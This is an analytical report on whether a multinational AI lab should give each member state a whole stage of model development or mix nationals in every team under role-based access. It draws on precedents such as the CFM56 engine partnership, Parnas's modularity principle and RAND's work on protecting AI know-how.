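# Dividing a multinational AI lab by national module or by mixed teams

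## The lab, its members and the two ways to divide the work

A multinational AI lab is an organisation in which several states jointly make frontier models, which are AI models at or near the best of their time. A member is a state that has joined the lab and can leave it. The members share the money, computers, staff and finished model, and they must decide how to divide the work. They can give each member one whole part of the work, so that one country prepares the training data and another runs the main training. Or they can put nationals of several members in every team and limit what each person can access. The choice matters most when a member leaves or threatens to leave.

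Countries usually build AI together because of the cost. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the cost of the most expensive training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the computing cluster behind it from $3 billion to over $20 billion. It warns that the method behind these figures is unreliable, but few mid-sized economies could pay even a fraction of these sums every year. The other reason is the fear of losing access to American models, a fear that grew after the US government suspended foreign use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

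### The five stages

Work on a model starts with data. Staff collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, check what the lab may lawfully use and decide how much of each kind to use. They also pay experts to write and label examples. According to Abecassis and colleagues, this expert material is the most expensive and the hardest to get, because companies usually produce it privately and don't share it.

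Training systems consist of thousands of specialised chips, the network that links them, and the software that splits one large calculation across the chips and restarts it when some fail. The people who work on this stage may never look at how the model behaves, but nobody else can train anything without them.

Pretraining uses most of the data. The model starts as a network of random numbers. It predicts the next piece of a text, and after each batch the software adjusts the numbers to make the predictions slightly better. A large run can last for months and is too expensive to repeat often, so researchers first run many small experiments to choose the network's shape and settings.

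A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but does little else reliably. In post-training, staff make it usable. They train it on worked examples, then let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that score well, such as correct solutions to maths problems.

Evaluation staff measure what the model can do, where it fails and whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Their results help the lab decide whether to release the model and show staff in the other stages which faults to fix.

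A handover is what one stage passes to the next, such as a dataset, a test report or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Work also passes back to earlier stages. Evaluators test checkpoints while pretraining is still under way, and post-training staff who find a weakness often want new data.

### What can leave with a member

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file containing them and has enough suitable chips can run the model without understanding how the lab made it. The recipe is the set of methods, settings and data choices the lab used to make the model. A state with only the weights could use the model and train it further for its own purposes, but it would struggle to build the successor. A state with only the recipe would have to pay for the computing again, but it would know how to use it.

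Part of the recipe is never written down. Engineers remember which setting made a run collapse and which promising idea wasted a month, and no access system can delete that knowledge. In *The Moonshot*, a plan for a frontier project outside the United States and China, Leicht (2026) wants to hire most of the engineers from the leading American labs because they would bring those labs' techniques with them. He calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage". He doesn't estimate how much one recruit would bring, and he expects recruits to bring less as labs wall off their teams from one another. A joint lab could lose techniques the same way when a departing member calls its nationals home.

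Patents would offer little protection. Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets because leading labs avoid revealing crucial technical information. A patent holder can stop others from using an invention even after publishing it, but a trade secret loses value with every outsider who learns it, so a joint lab has to think about who learns what before anyone leaves.

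In practice, the lab divides its know-how into compartments, each protected separately and open only to people on its list. One compartment might cover the filters for web text, and another the settings that keep a large training run stable.

### Two designs and four tests

A national module is a whole stage that one member owns, staffs and usually hosts in its own territory. The other members receive the handover and need not see the work behind it. A mixed team also handles one stage, but its staff are nationals of several members. Because this gives people from different states access to the same secrets, the lab combines it with role-based access, which lets people open only what their assigned role needs. For example, someone who tunes the filters for French text can open that text and the filtering code, but not the weights.

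Four tests bear on the choice between them.

Exit leakage is the know-how and files a member can still use after it leaves. Two measures help to estimate it. Coverage is the share of the lab's compartments that one member's nationals together know, so it roughly measures what that member would take. A compartment's holding count is the number of members whose nationals know it. If the count is one, that member may take the lab's only working knowledge of the compartment when it leaves. If the count is five, the lab keeps that knowledge when any one member leaves, but each of the five would still take the secret with it.

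A choke point is a stage, site or key that lets one member stop the lab by withholding it. The key may be a cryptographic one that unlocks the weights. In escrow, a neutral holder keeps a copy of files and documents and releases it on agreed conditions. This can weaken a choke point, but it doesn't cover knowledge that people never wrote down.

Coordination cost is the time, money and staff that go into making the parts fit together. Teams in different countries wait for one another's handovers and argue over formats. In a mixed team, two colleagues may lose hours because one lacks clearance for a file the other has open.

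Unequal access causes resentment when some members see or decide more than others. It becomes two-tier membership if some members or their nationals have lasting access or votes that others lack. A lab may choose this openly, as in Leicht's proposal to let further states buy guaranteed access at a level below full membership, without full voting rights so that decisions stay quick. Two tiers can also develop gradually if security officers keep turning down applicants from the same country.

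These tests conflict, because a lab that teaches every compartment to every member removes the choke points that come from exclusive knowledge but also maximises what each member can take away.

### Where joint labs stand in late 2026

No group of states yet runs a joint frontier lab. The nearest thing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which the French presidency announced on 2 December 2026 (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*). France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg back it, with support from the European Commission. Libnanews reported in *Intelligence artificielle* that the states are preparing a consortium to pool public computing time. The consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit research company, which will hire the researchers, pick the projects and allocate the computing time. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and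 the German firm Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help.

EFAI is still only a plan. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* gives 2027 as the start of operations and describes a research programme that goes beyond today's large language models to models of the physical world and tools for science. The seven states are considering a modest 100 million processor-hours of public computing a year, or about 11,400 chips running around the clock. Leicht guesses that a project able to match an American lab would need about 3 million chips, though he admits he could be far off. According to Libnanews, the launch document does not specify which states will supply the hours or from which sites, and it sets no licence terms for the models or their weights. The founders have yet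 to choose the lab's leadership, which will set the first programmes.

France, Germany and the Commission were driving an earlier plan, the "European Frontier AI Initiative", which was probably EFAI's forerunner and was due to launch in late March 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*. The plan drew one direct suggestion about nationality, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* suggested teams of mixed nationalities and affiliations because they could help money and computing move smoothly to the most promising projects. It cited CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose researchers hold more than 100 nationalities. It flagged intellectual property and cross-border data as problems to manage, but did not work out what a departing state's nationals would know. CERN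 is an imperfect guide on that point because it publishes its physics, while a frontier lab would have secrets to keep.

The fullest proposal for a joint lab remains the November 2025 blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It is addressed to "bridge powers", states with real AI talent, data and computers but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. Abecassis and colleagues propose a few core facilities, fewer than the number of participating states, because a critical mass of researchers has to work in the same place. Members could contribute money, computing, data or people, and receive licences and access in proportion. The authors acknowledge that multinational frontier development has no direct precedent.

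The blueprint can support either design. It has fewer facilities than members, so some members would host no core facility, which fits poorly with giving every member a national module. But it also calls for a structure that exploits each member's comparative advantage, and contributions in kind encourage specialisation, since a state that provides the computing centre will probably end up running it. The blueprint includes pooled pretraining as a base for varied later uses, but it has no rule for which nationals staff which stage.

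Leicht, writing in June 2026, is more worried about members leaving. He thinks the likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given their ties to Washington. He expects the United States to draw participants away one at a time, for example by offering a close ally large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. He proposes committing most of the funding, talent and infrastructure in advance, in a form that a departing member cannot take back. That could work for money and perhaps for buildings, but it is hard to see how it would work for talent, given his own account of how much people carry with them when they change employers.

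Later events give his worry some support. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). The signatories include Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, the last of which is one of Leicht's three founders. Germany, the Netherlands and the Commission, all involved in EFAI, were expected to follow. The declaration shows that likely members of a joint lab have other commitments, which Washington could use as leverage. It does not create or forbid such a lab.

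Leicht's institutional design only partly settles how to divide the work inside the lab. He wants an organisation built like a private company, spread over several cities so that no single jurisdiction can do too much damage, with a founding group of about seven drawn from the participating nationalities. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" as its link to the project. He would absorb existing national firms without preserving their structures, which points towards mixed teams, but the design doesn't assign stages of the work to countries or limit access by nationality. His budget of $500 billion over four years also shows how far the idea is from present politics. Even that is less than five American companies were expected to invest in 2026 alone, which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* (2026) puts at more than $700 billion.

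Whether states should build such a lab at all is a separate dispute. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, October 2026) treats pooling as one strategy among several, alongside faster adoption and a strong position in the supply chain. The best choice depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Combining these two variables gives four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the means and the motive to restrict its best models. A joint lab would be most valuable where the gap is large, but it would be hardest to keep at the frontier where progress is also fast.

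Winter-Levy and his co-authors add that leverage over the supply chain is useful in almost every scenario. They are writing about chips and materials, but a government that follows this advice in trade has an obvious motive to want the same leverage inside a shared lab, and running a whole stage of the work itself would provide it.

### A five-member example

An invented lab makes the two designs easier to compare. It has five members, A to E, and 500 technical staff, 100 from each member. Its work has five stages, each with 100 staff and ten compartments. All 50 compartments are equally valuable.

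| Stage | Owner, if the lab uses modules | What one compartment might hold | Main handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A | Filters for web text | Dataset |
| Training systems | B | Software that restarts a run after chips fail | Working cluster and its software |
| Pretraining | C | Settings that keep a large run stable | Checkpoint |
| Post-training | D | Scoring rules for coding tasks | Model ready for testing |
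| Evaluation | E | Unpublished tests of hacking skill | Test report |

With national modules, all 100 people in a stage come from the member that owns it. With mixed teams, each stage has 20 nationals of each member. If one member recalls its nationals, the lab loses 100 people either way. With modules, one stage loses its entire staff, while with mixed teams every stage keeps 80 of its 100 people.

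The example is simpler than any real lab would be, so its results are illustrative. In a real lab, members would differ in size and skill, some staff would hold two passports or come from non-member countries, and a handful of compartments would probably be worth more than all the others together. Leicht's project would employ about 3,000 technical staff, six times as many as the lab in the example.

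Under modules, if nobody learns another stage's secrets, A's nationals know 10 of the 50 compartments, so A's coverage is 20%. Every compartment has a holding count of one. Under mixed teams, both numbers depend on the lists rather than the headcount. If every list names at least one national of each member, A's coverage is 100% and every holding count is five. If the lists exclude A's nationals from 30 compartments, A's coverage falls to 40%, although the same 100 people still work at the lab.

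## Giving each member a whole stage

To set up national modules, the lab first lists each stage's inputs, outputs and secrets. It then tabulates what each stage needs from the others, places the boundaries where the least has to cross them, and writes a contract for each handover. It assigns stages to members last, because assigning them earlier would fix the boundaries before anyone knows what has to cross them. Governments will want to start with the assignment, since it decides who gets the jobs and the prestige.

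### Listing what each stage needs

For pretraining, the inputs are the dataset, the cluster and its software. The output is the base checkpoint, saved when pretraining ends. The secrets are the settings that kept the run stable, the reasons for the network's shape and the record of what failed. Staff should list each compartment's secrets separately, because nobody can protect something as vague as "pretraining know-how".

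The table below does this for the five-member example, so its contents are illustrative. Each row shows what one stage needs, and each column shows which stage supplies it.

| Stage in need | From data (A) | From training systems (B) | From pretraining (C) | From post-training (D) | From evaluation (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | – | Computing time for filtering | Results of small runs on different mixes | Requests for new examples | Topics where the model fails |
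| Training systems | File sizes and formats | – | Size and shape of the network | Pattern of computing load | Number of test runs |
| Pretraining | Dataset | Working cluster and software | – | Faults that later training can't repair | Scores of early checkpoints |
| Post-training | Worked examples from experts | Software to run and alter the model | Base checkpoint | – | Test report |
| Evaluation | Sources, to see if test questions leaked in | Machines to run the model | Early checkpoints | Model ready for testing | – |

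All 20 cells between different stages contain a need. Ten run forwards, from an earlier stage to a later one, and ten run backwards. A simple pipeline diagram leaves out the backward needs. These are usually small, perhaps a page of text, but they often contain judgements about what works, and those judgements are part of the recipe. If D asks A for 5,000 more examples of a certain kind of legal reasoning, A learns where the model is weak and what D plans to do about it.

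### What each handover gives away

When A delivers the dataset, C's staff can read and copy it, including the expensive examples written by experts, and measure how much of it is code or French. They don't see the text A threw out or the filters it used, although they could guess some filters by comparing the dataset with the public web.

A could instead keep its data at home. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short companion to the 2025 blueprint, points to work on federated learning by the University of Bristol and GENCI, France's national computing agency. In this method, each computing centre trains the model on its own data and sends out only the resulting changes. A's machines need a copy of the model to do this, so A protects its dataset and also receives the weights, which it would not have had under a simple handover.

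B hands over a working cluster. The other members learn how to run jobs on it and how fast it is, but they don't need to see the code that splits a calculation across the chips. B's staff may learn much more about the other members, because people who administer machines can usually read what is on them. Unless the lab encrypts its files and restricts the administrators, B can reach A's dataset, C's checkpoints and D's scoring rules. A lab that examines only its formal handovers will overlook this access.

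D's handover to E is easier to control. Evaluators need to run the model but rarely need to change it, so they can usually send questions to a service and read the answers without receiving the model file. E needs more access for safety tests that require retraining, such as checking whether an outsider could remove the model's refusals.

If E's test report gives only total scores, D has little idea what to fix. But if it includes the questions, D's staff can train the model on them, which would make the next round of scores worthless. E can avoid this by giving D one set of questions for practice and keeping a separate set for the real test.

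### The base checkpoint

The hardest handover is from pretraining to post-training, because D's staff have to run the base checkpoint and change its weights. If C sends them the checkpoint, they learn the network's exact architecture, which they need to run the model. They don't learn why C chose that architecture, which training settings it used or what it tried first.

Coverage figures don't measure this loss. D's coverage is still 20% after it receives the file, but D now has the result of the lab's most expensive run and can keep it after leaving. The lab therefore also needs a list of which member holds which files.

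A recent European model gives an idea of what a holder can do. In July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released a model for the EU's 24 official languages (Slator, 2026). The department built it on Mixtral, an open model, using multilingual data from the EU institutions, so it did not have to repeat Mixtral's original training. The department published both a base version and an instruction-following version.

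C can keep the file on its own machines and offer D a controlled service for training the model. D sends in training examples, scoring rules and settings, C's machines carry out the training, and D gets back scores and sample answers. This lets D improve the model without being able to leave with it.

This arrangement has drawbacks, mostly for D. D's researchers can't look inside the model when a run goes wrong. They also have to put their scoring rules on C's machines, which exposes D's secret to protect C's. C can halt D's work by switching the service off. A neutral site could host the service, but both members would have to trust the host with their secrets. The protection is incomplete too, because a patient user can copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on the service's answers.

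An adapter, a small set of extra weights that works on top of an existing model, would at least keep the two members' work separate, because D could deliver it without changing C's weights. CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe* lists adapters for Germanic languages among the results of TrustLLM, an EU research project. D would still need the base model, or a service that runs it, to train the adapter.

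How much this matters depends on who gets the finished model. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. They also expect joint development to free members' companies to concentrate on post-training and applications, which would give firms in every member state access to the base checkpoint or to a service for altering it. If every member will receive the finished weights, hiding the base checkpoint from D achieves little, because post-training leaves most of what the model learned in place. The lab should settle who gets the finished model before it pays for a controlled service.

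### A jet engine with a sealed core

The strongest precedent for hiding one partner's module inside a joint product is the CFM56, an airliner engine that General Electric (GE) developed with Snecma, France's state-owned engine maker. GE wanted to use the core of the F101, its engine for the American B-1 bomber. CFM International, the partners' joint company, describes the core as the compressor, the combustor and the high-pressure turbine. In 1972 the Nixon administration refused an export licence. According to *'Bowled Over With A Feather'* (Kennedy, 2019), a history published by GE, the Treasury Secretary objected that the licence would give a foreign government critical technology years before the engine entered service on the bomber.

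GE then changed the division of work. *Revised Proposal for Export of the B–1 Bomber Engine to France*, a 1973 memo to Nixon from his adviser Flanigan, describes the compromise. GE itself would integrate the engine, carry out the most sensitive tests in the United States and export no cores until late 1974. It also offered the US government a $20,000 royalty per engine. Nixon approved the licence on condition that France agreed to protect the technology. *Approval of an International Jet Engine Cooperative Arrangement* (Connor, 1976), a White House file on a later engine deal, includes the terms. GE would make the cores in the United States and deliver them to Snecma as a "black box", with no detailed design, development or production technology. Snecma would provide the rest of the engine.

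The partners were able to work this way. *CFM56 Turbofan Engines*, an early paper on the programme, records four engines on test, two in each country, and reports that the partners were overcoming the barriers of distance and language. Kennedy writes that by 2019 the joint company's orders and deliveries were approaching 35,000 engines.

There is also some evidence that the seal held. A later National Academies assessment concluded that Snecma did its share of the work to American standards but still lacked a complete technology base, particularly in advanced compressors, combustors and high-temperature turbines, which are the parts inside the core. This doesn't prove that the seal caused the gap, since Snecma started out behind and nobody can say what it would have learned with full access. France was also doing its own research, and Snecma later took charge of the core of the SaM146, a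 Franco-Russian engine that first ran in 2008.

The arrangement depended on how unequal the partners were. Connor's file describes Snecma as a small company that accepted a lesser position to improve its international standing, while GE expected to learn little from Snecma and was privately pleased with the restriction. When Pratt & Whitney, GE's American rival, proposed the JT-10D engine with Rolls-Royce, officials concluded that Rolls-Royce would reject a lesser position, so they let it work on the core but limited what it could learn.

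According to an interagency study in the same file, know-how was likely to spread beyond the JT-10D plan anyway. People on a joint team naturally share what they know to get the job done, and a lead partner will help when a technical setback threatens the whole programme. The CFM56 programme has also become more open. Engineers at the two companies are now "by necessity open with each other" about technology development, according to a sponsored article in FlightGlobal, although each company still owns the rights to its own part.

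A checkpoint would be much harder to seal than an engine core. Snecma had to attach its parts to the core but didn't have to reshape the turbine blades inside, whereas post-training changes the weights themselves. Someone who took a core apart would still need the right alloys, casting methods and coatings to make another, and the JT-10D study attributed much of the American lead to such manufacturing techniques. Copying a checkpoint takes only a file transfer, which leaves the original in place and produces a copy that works just as well.

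In its comments on the JT-10D, NASA did not object to the partners exchanging finished designs and hardware, provided that Pratt & Whitney kept back its advanced design methods and manufacturing know-how. That rule protects most of what is valuable in an engine, but with an AI model it would protect the training recipe and give the partners the weights.

### Where to put the boundaries

Software engineers have long had to decide how to divide a project among teams that shouldn't need to know the details of each other's work. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program. The program takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by moving words from the front to the back, and lists the results alphabetically.

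The first division followed the order of processing, with separate modules to read the lines, rotate them, sort them and print them. They all relied on the way the lines were stored in memory, so a programmer who changed the storage had to change every module. In the second division, one module stored the lines, and the others could read them only by calling that module for a particular character in a particular word, so a change in storage affected only that module.

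Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module hides a design decision from the others and exposes as little as possible about how it works. He concluded that it is "almost always incorrect" to begin dividing a system from a flowchart. Designers should start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and build a module around each.

The five stages of making a model form a flowchart, so national modules divide the work in the way Parnas warned against. His example was tiny, and he wanted to make programs easy to change and understand, not to prevent theft. But the problem he described does occur in AI training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose training schedule alternated between giving the languages equal shares of the text and giving them their natural shares. In the five-member lab, such a schedule would involve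 both A, which prepares the text, and C, which runs the training. If A delivers one finished mixture, C can't vary the shares. If A delivers each language separately, with labels for source and quality, C alone can set the schedule, without learning how A filtered the text.

*Modularity and Intellectual Property Protection* (Baldwin and Henkel, 2015) is about theft. It describes the porcelain works at Meissen, where the Elector of Saxony had imprisoned the inventor to protect his monopoly. When the inventor was near death, the Elector ordered him to teach one successor the formula for the paste and another the secrets of the glaze, so that neither could make porcelain alone.

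In the formal model, an owner has to reveal valuable knowledge to the people who work with it. Some are trustworthy, and others will take it to a rival business if that pays better than staying. The owner can take the risk, license the knowledge to them in advance, or pay them enough to stay loyal. Dividing the knowledge into modules makes trusting people less risky and paying for their loyalty less expensive, because fewer people know each part and each part is worth less alone. The benefit grows with complementarity, the degree to which each part's value depends on the others.

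Baldwin and Henkel also consider "clans", groups whose members act together, and mention nationality as one feature by which an employer could select them. If a whole clan works on one module, the clan and the module boundary each strengthen the protection the other provides. But if its members work on several modules and talk to each other, they can combine the knowledge that the boundaries were meant to separate. This is the best theoretical argument for national modules over mixed teams, at least where a government can recall its nationals and ask them what they know.

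The model fits a joint lab imperfectly because it has a single owner who fears that employees will leave with its secrets, whereas the lab's members own the secrets together and are also the ones who may leave with them. The comparison with porcelain also fails for the base checkpoint. Paste is of little use without glaze, but a base checkpoint is valuable by itself, so dividing up the know-how protects the recipe much better than it protects the weights.

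In *IP Modularity*, Henkel, Baldwin and Shih (2013) recommend aligning a product's architecture with its intellectual property. For the lab, that suggests putting pretraining and post-training in one module. Two of the 20 needs in the table then become internal, including the base checkpoint. The other 18 still cross a boundary, but E can test early checkpoints through a service.

Merging the two stages has drawbacks. In the example, the member that owned both would have a coverage of 40% instead of 20% and would have to find twice as many staff. Merging them would also leave four modules for five members. The lab could make a fifth by splitting the data stage into web text and expert examples, which come from different suppliers and depend little on each other.

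### Writing the contract and assigning the stages

Each handover needs a written contract that covers the format, the quality tests, the delivery dates and the right to inspect. For the dataset, the format would include file types, labels for language and source, a licence record and a version number. The contract should require only what the receiver needs. Parnas thought he had made an error in his own better design by fixing the order of the rotated lines, because this ruled out other ways of building the program and benefited nobody.

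C must be able to run the quality tests without knowing how A made the dataset. It can measure the share of duplicates and of text in the wrong language. A better test is to train a small model on a sample and check its score, since this comes closest to measuring what C wants from the data. The contract should state the minimum score, how long C has to reject a delivery, and who pays for the idle chips if a replacement comes late.

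Inspection is harder to settle. If C can never look inside A's module, it has to take A's word when something goes wrong, but unlimited access would leave A with no secrets. A reasonable compromise is to let a failed test trigger an inspection by a neutral expert, who sees only the relevant compartment and reports the cause of the fault without revealing the method. The right to an inspection should last well beyond delivery, because a flaw in the data may show up only months later in the trained model.

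A contract for a checkpoint also has to limit the number of copies, name the machines that may hold them and say what the receiver may do with the model. It could borrow from the JT-10D licence, which allowed each partner only the core know-how essential to its own tasks and required US government approval before anything on a list of "Crown Jewels" could be transferred. More advanced versions of the engine needed fresh approval, which would suit a lab whose next model may be far more capable than the one the members had in mind when they signed. The contract should also say what happens to the module if its owner leaves.

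Once the boundaries and contracts are in place, the lab can assign the stages. Skill and resources matter most, so a member with cheap electricity and experience with large computing centres is a natural host for training systems. But the host can access other members' files, so the others must trust it, or it must accept encryption and outside inspection.

Evaluation should go to a member that doesn't also train the model, since few people judge their own work harshly. The lab should also consider which members are likely to leave together. If C and D are close allies and both leave, they take 20 compartments and the base checkpoint with them, and could continue with little interruption. Separating them is easy at this point, although rivalry over the most prestigious stages may make it harder.

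### How OpenEuroLLM divides its work

OpenEuroLLM is the closest existing case of institutions in several countries dividing up the stages of building a language model. The EU-funded project is developing open models for all the official EU languages. It includes 20 research institutions and companies (AI Sweden, *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty*, 2026), and Charles University in Prague coordinates it (Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, *OpenEuroLLM*).

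The project divides the work into packages, but leading a package doesn't mean owning a whole stage. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany leads the package on evaluation and also works on pretraining, where it looks for rules for predicting larger models' results from those of small ones. The computing also comes from several countries. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced more than 10 million chip-hours on four European supercomputers, equivalent to about 1,140 chips running around the clock for a year.

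By March 2026 the project had released reference models with 2 billion parameters for various languages. It had also trained others of that size to find the best proportion of each language in the training data (OpenEuroLLM, 2026). OpenEuroLLM's timetable, *OELLM's Deliverables*, scheduled the first dataset release and the first main models for 31 July 2026. Tübingen AI Center's *OpenEuroLLM* describes plans for a model with 8 billion parameters, followed by a larger one.

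The tests of language proportions address the same decision that falls between A and C in the five-member lab. OpenEuroLLM can make that decision by running experiments and letting everyone read the results, because it intends to publish its data and models anyway. Its experience can help with planning deliverables and dates across many institutions, but it can't show whether a stage works when its owner hides how it is done.

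### Signs of a bad boundary

The clearest sign of trouble is one team repeatedly asking to see inside another's module. A single request may mean that someone forgot to put something in the contract. But if D's staff ask C about its data mix after every checkpoint, they probably need that information to do their job, and the lab should either add it to the handover or move the boundary. Managers should log these requests and the reasons for them, because staff who get tired of asking will get the information informally from a colleague.

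Contracts that grow with every delivery are a sign of the same fault, as are changes in one module that force changes in two or three others. Another sign is a long argument about whether the data or the training made a model weak, if neither side can settle it without opening the other's files. A member may also quietly start rebuilding a stage that belongs to someone else, perhaps because it is preparing to leave, but perhaps only because it can't do its own work with what it receives.

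## Mixing nationals in every team under role-based access

Under national modules, the lab protects its secrets at the boundaries between members. Mixed teams have no such boundaries, so the lab has to control each person's access according to their role.

### Users, roles and permissions

Role-based access control is much older than frontier AI. NIST's *RBAC Library*, a reading list from the American standards agency, traces the formal model to a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn. A version of the model became a US national standard in 2004. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) gives the description that best fits a joint lab.

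Their basic model has three sets. Users (U) are people. Roles (R) are jobs within the organisation, such as tuning the filters for web text. Permissions (P) are approvals to do one kind of thing to one kind of object, such as reading a file or starting a training run. Two relations connect the sets. User assignment (UA) lists which users have which roles, and permission assignment (PA) lists which permissions belong to which roles. Nobody receives a permission directly. A user u can use exactly these permissions:

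{p in P : for some role r in R, (u, r) is in UA and (p, r) is in PA}

Someone with two roles therefore has the permissions of both, but can choose to activate only the role needed for the task at hand. When an engineer changes jobs, an administrator changes one or two pairs in UA instead of hundreds of file settings. The lab can also look up who is in a role as easily as what the role gives access to, which is useful when five governments want to know what each other's nationals can see.

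The table applies the model to part of the data stage in the five-member lab, so its contents are illustrative. The permissions column shows what each role is permitted to do (PA), and the next column summarises, by nationality, who is assigned to each role (UA).

| Role | Task | Permissions | Members whose nationals hold it | May not also be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter engineer | Improve the filters for web text | Read raw text; read and change filter code | A, B, C | Mix planner, release manager |
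| Example editor | Commission and check expert examples | Read and change the examples | C, D, E | Release manager |
| Mix planner | Choose each source's share of the dataset | Run the filters without reading their code; read results of small training runs | B, D, E | Filter engineer |
| Release manager | Send the dataset to pretraining | Read quality reports; approve and send the dataset | A, D, E | Filter engineer, example editor |
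| Access administrator | Put people into roles | Change role membership, but open no data | A, C, E | Any other role |

### Setting up the roles

To define roles, the lab starts by writing down the minimum access each task requires. Job titles are a poor starting point because "senior researcher" doesn't describe a task, and a role with that name will gradually accumulate every permission that senior researchers request.

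Permissions should be narrow. In the table, the mix planner can run the filters but can't read their code. Sandhu and colleagues give a similar example from accounting, where a system should be able to let a role credit an account without letting it debit the account. *Baseline Security Controls*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, recommends using roles to restrict who may start or change an AI training run.

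Managers are a special problem because many systems let a senior role inherit everything its junior roles can open. If the head of the data stage inherits access to all ten of that stage's compartments, appointing one person can raise a member's coverage by 20 percentage points. Sandhu and colleagues describe "private roles", whose permissions don't pass upwards. With these, the head of the stage could see schedules and quality scores without seeing the filters.

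The lab then assigns people to roles and forbids some combinations of roles. The standard example of a forbidden combination is a purchasing manager who also runs accounts payable, because that person could place a fictitious order and pay for it. In the table, a filter engineer can't be a release manager, since nobody should approve their own work. A filter engineer also can't be a mix planner, because one person would then know both how the filters work and how much they help.

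These exclusions apply to individuals, so two people from the same country can each hold one of the two roles and share what they know. Baldwin and Henkel describe this risk with their "clans". For a few critical pairs of roles, the lab could bar any one member's nationals from holding both. In the table, B's nationals hold both filter and mix roles, so B would have to give one up.

The lab also needs to monitor administrators, because one from A could add compatriots to every list. Separating the permission to manage access from the permission to use it, as Sandhu and colleagues do, wouldn't prevent this. The lab should require administrators from two different members to approve each addition. It should also limit each person to one account, since someone with two could hold mutually exclusive roles.

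Team leaders then review the lists, perhaps every three months, and remove anyone who no longer needs access. Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST survey of 28 organisations which found that people move in and out of roles faster than the roles' permissions change. That suggests checking who holds each role more often than what the role permits. But the survey dates from 1993, and a research role at an AI lab may change a good deal in a year.

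When somebody leaves, the lab revokes their access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) on protecting the know-how behind AI models, describes what this involves. The employer closes accounts and building access, recovers devices, confirms that the person has returned or deleted any files in personal accounts, and reminds them of their duty of confidentiality. If a member country leaves the five-member lab, the lab has to do this for 100 people at once. It therefore needs a tested way to find every account by nationality, and some of the administrators who would normally do the work may be among those leaving.

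### The cap and the floor

The standard role-based access model ignores nationality, so a multinational lab has to add two rules. A cap limits each member's coverage, which is the share of compartments its people know, and a floor sets the minimum number of members with people in each compartment. With a cap of 60% and a floor of three, no member would know more than 30 of the 50 compartments, and every compartment would have people from at least three members. Raising the floor increases coverage, so the lab has to choose the two numbers together.

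Software can enforce the cap. When an administrator asks to add one of A's nationals to a list, the system counts the compartments that A's nationals already know and rejects the request if the addition would take A over the limit.

The count has to include everything people have learned since they joined, but an ordinary access system records only what they can open today. Suppose A's nationals can open 30 compartments, and then some of them move out of five and into five new ones. The system still shows 30, but A's nationals now know the contents of 35, or 70% of the total. Routine job changes can therefore break the cap even when current access stays within it, so the lab needs a permanent record of who has been on each list.

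The floor is harder to enforce. A system can refuse a request to add someone, but it can't stop a member from resigning or falling ill. Sandhu and colleagues doubted for this reason that software could enforce minimum numbers. They asked how the system would know that someone had disappeared from a role, and what it could do about it. The lab could set off a warning when a compartment is down to one member above the floor, and train a successor before it needs one.

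Being on a list is also weak evidence of skill. Somebody who read the documents once could leave with a valuable idea but might be useless in an emergency. That person should count towards the cap but not towards the floor, which should include only people who have recently done the work. The lab therefore has to keep separate counts for the cap and the floor.

### What RAND's study adds

In a RAND study published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the know-how they want to protect "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. The term covers most of what this lab would call its recipe. At a workshop in May 2025, twenty specialists, ten in person and ten remote, rated how feasible each kind of attack was for attackers of different strength and how well various defences would work. The RAND team compared the two sets of ratings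 to find where the defences were too weak or stricter than necessary, and added interviews and a literature search.

The results are therefore expert judgements, and nobody has tested them on a working lab. Most of the participants specialised in security, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research. That may matter most for the stricter measures, which the participants found hardest to agree on. They broadly accepted that these measures are effective but expensive, and disagreed about whether the protection is worth the lost productivity.

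The study lists 44 ways to steal know-how, in nine categories. Of these, 38 come from an earlier RAND report on protecting weights. The six new ones are mostly about people and what they can see or hear. They include watching a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee into a seemingly innocent conversation, and learning secrets from former employees, who may not realise that what they remember is confidential. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees.

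The study also found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Some of the most important ideas in AI can be explained in a brief conversation. The cap may therefore fail to protect them, because a member with low coverage may still know the compartment that contains them.

The study then describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker and each including the measures of the levels below.

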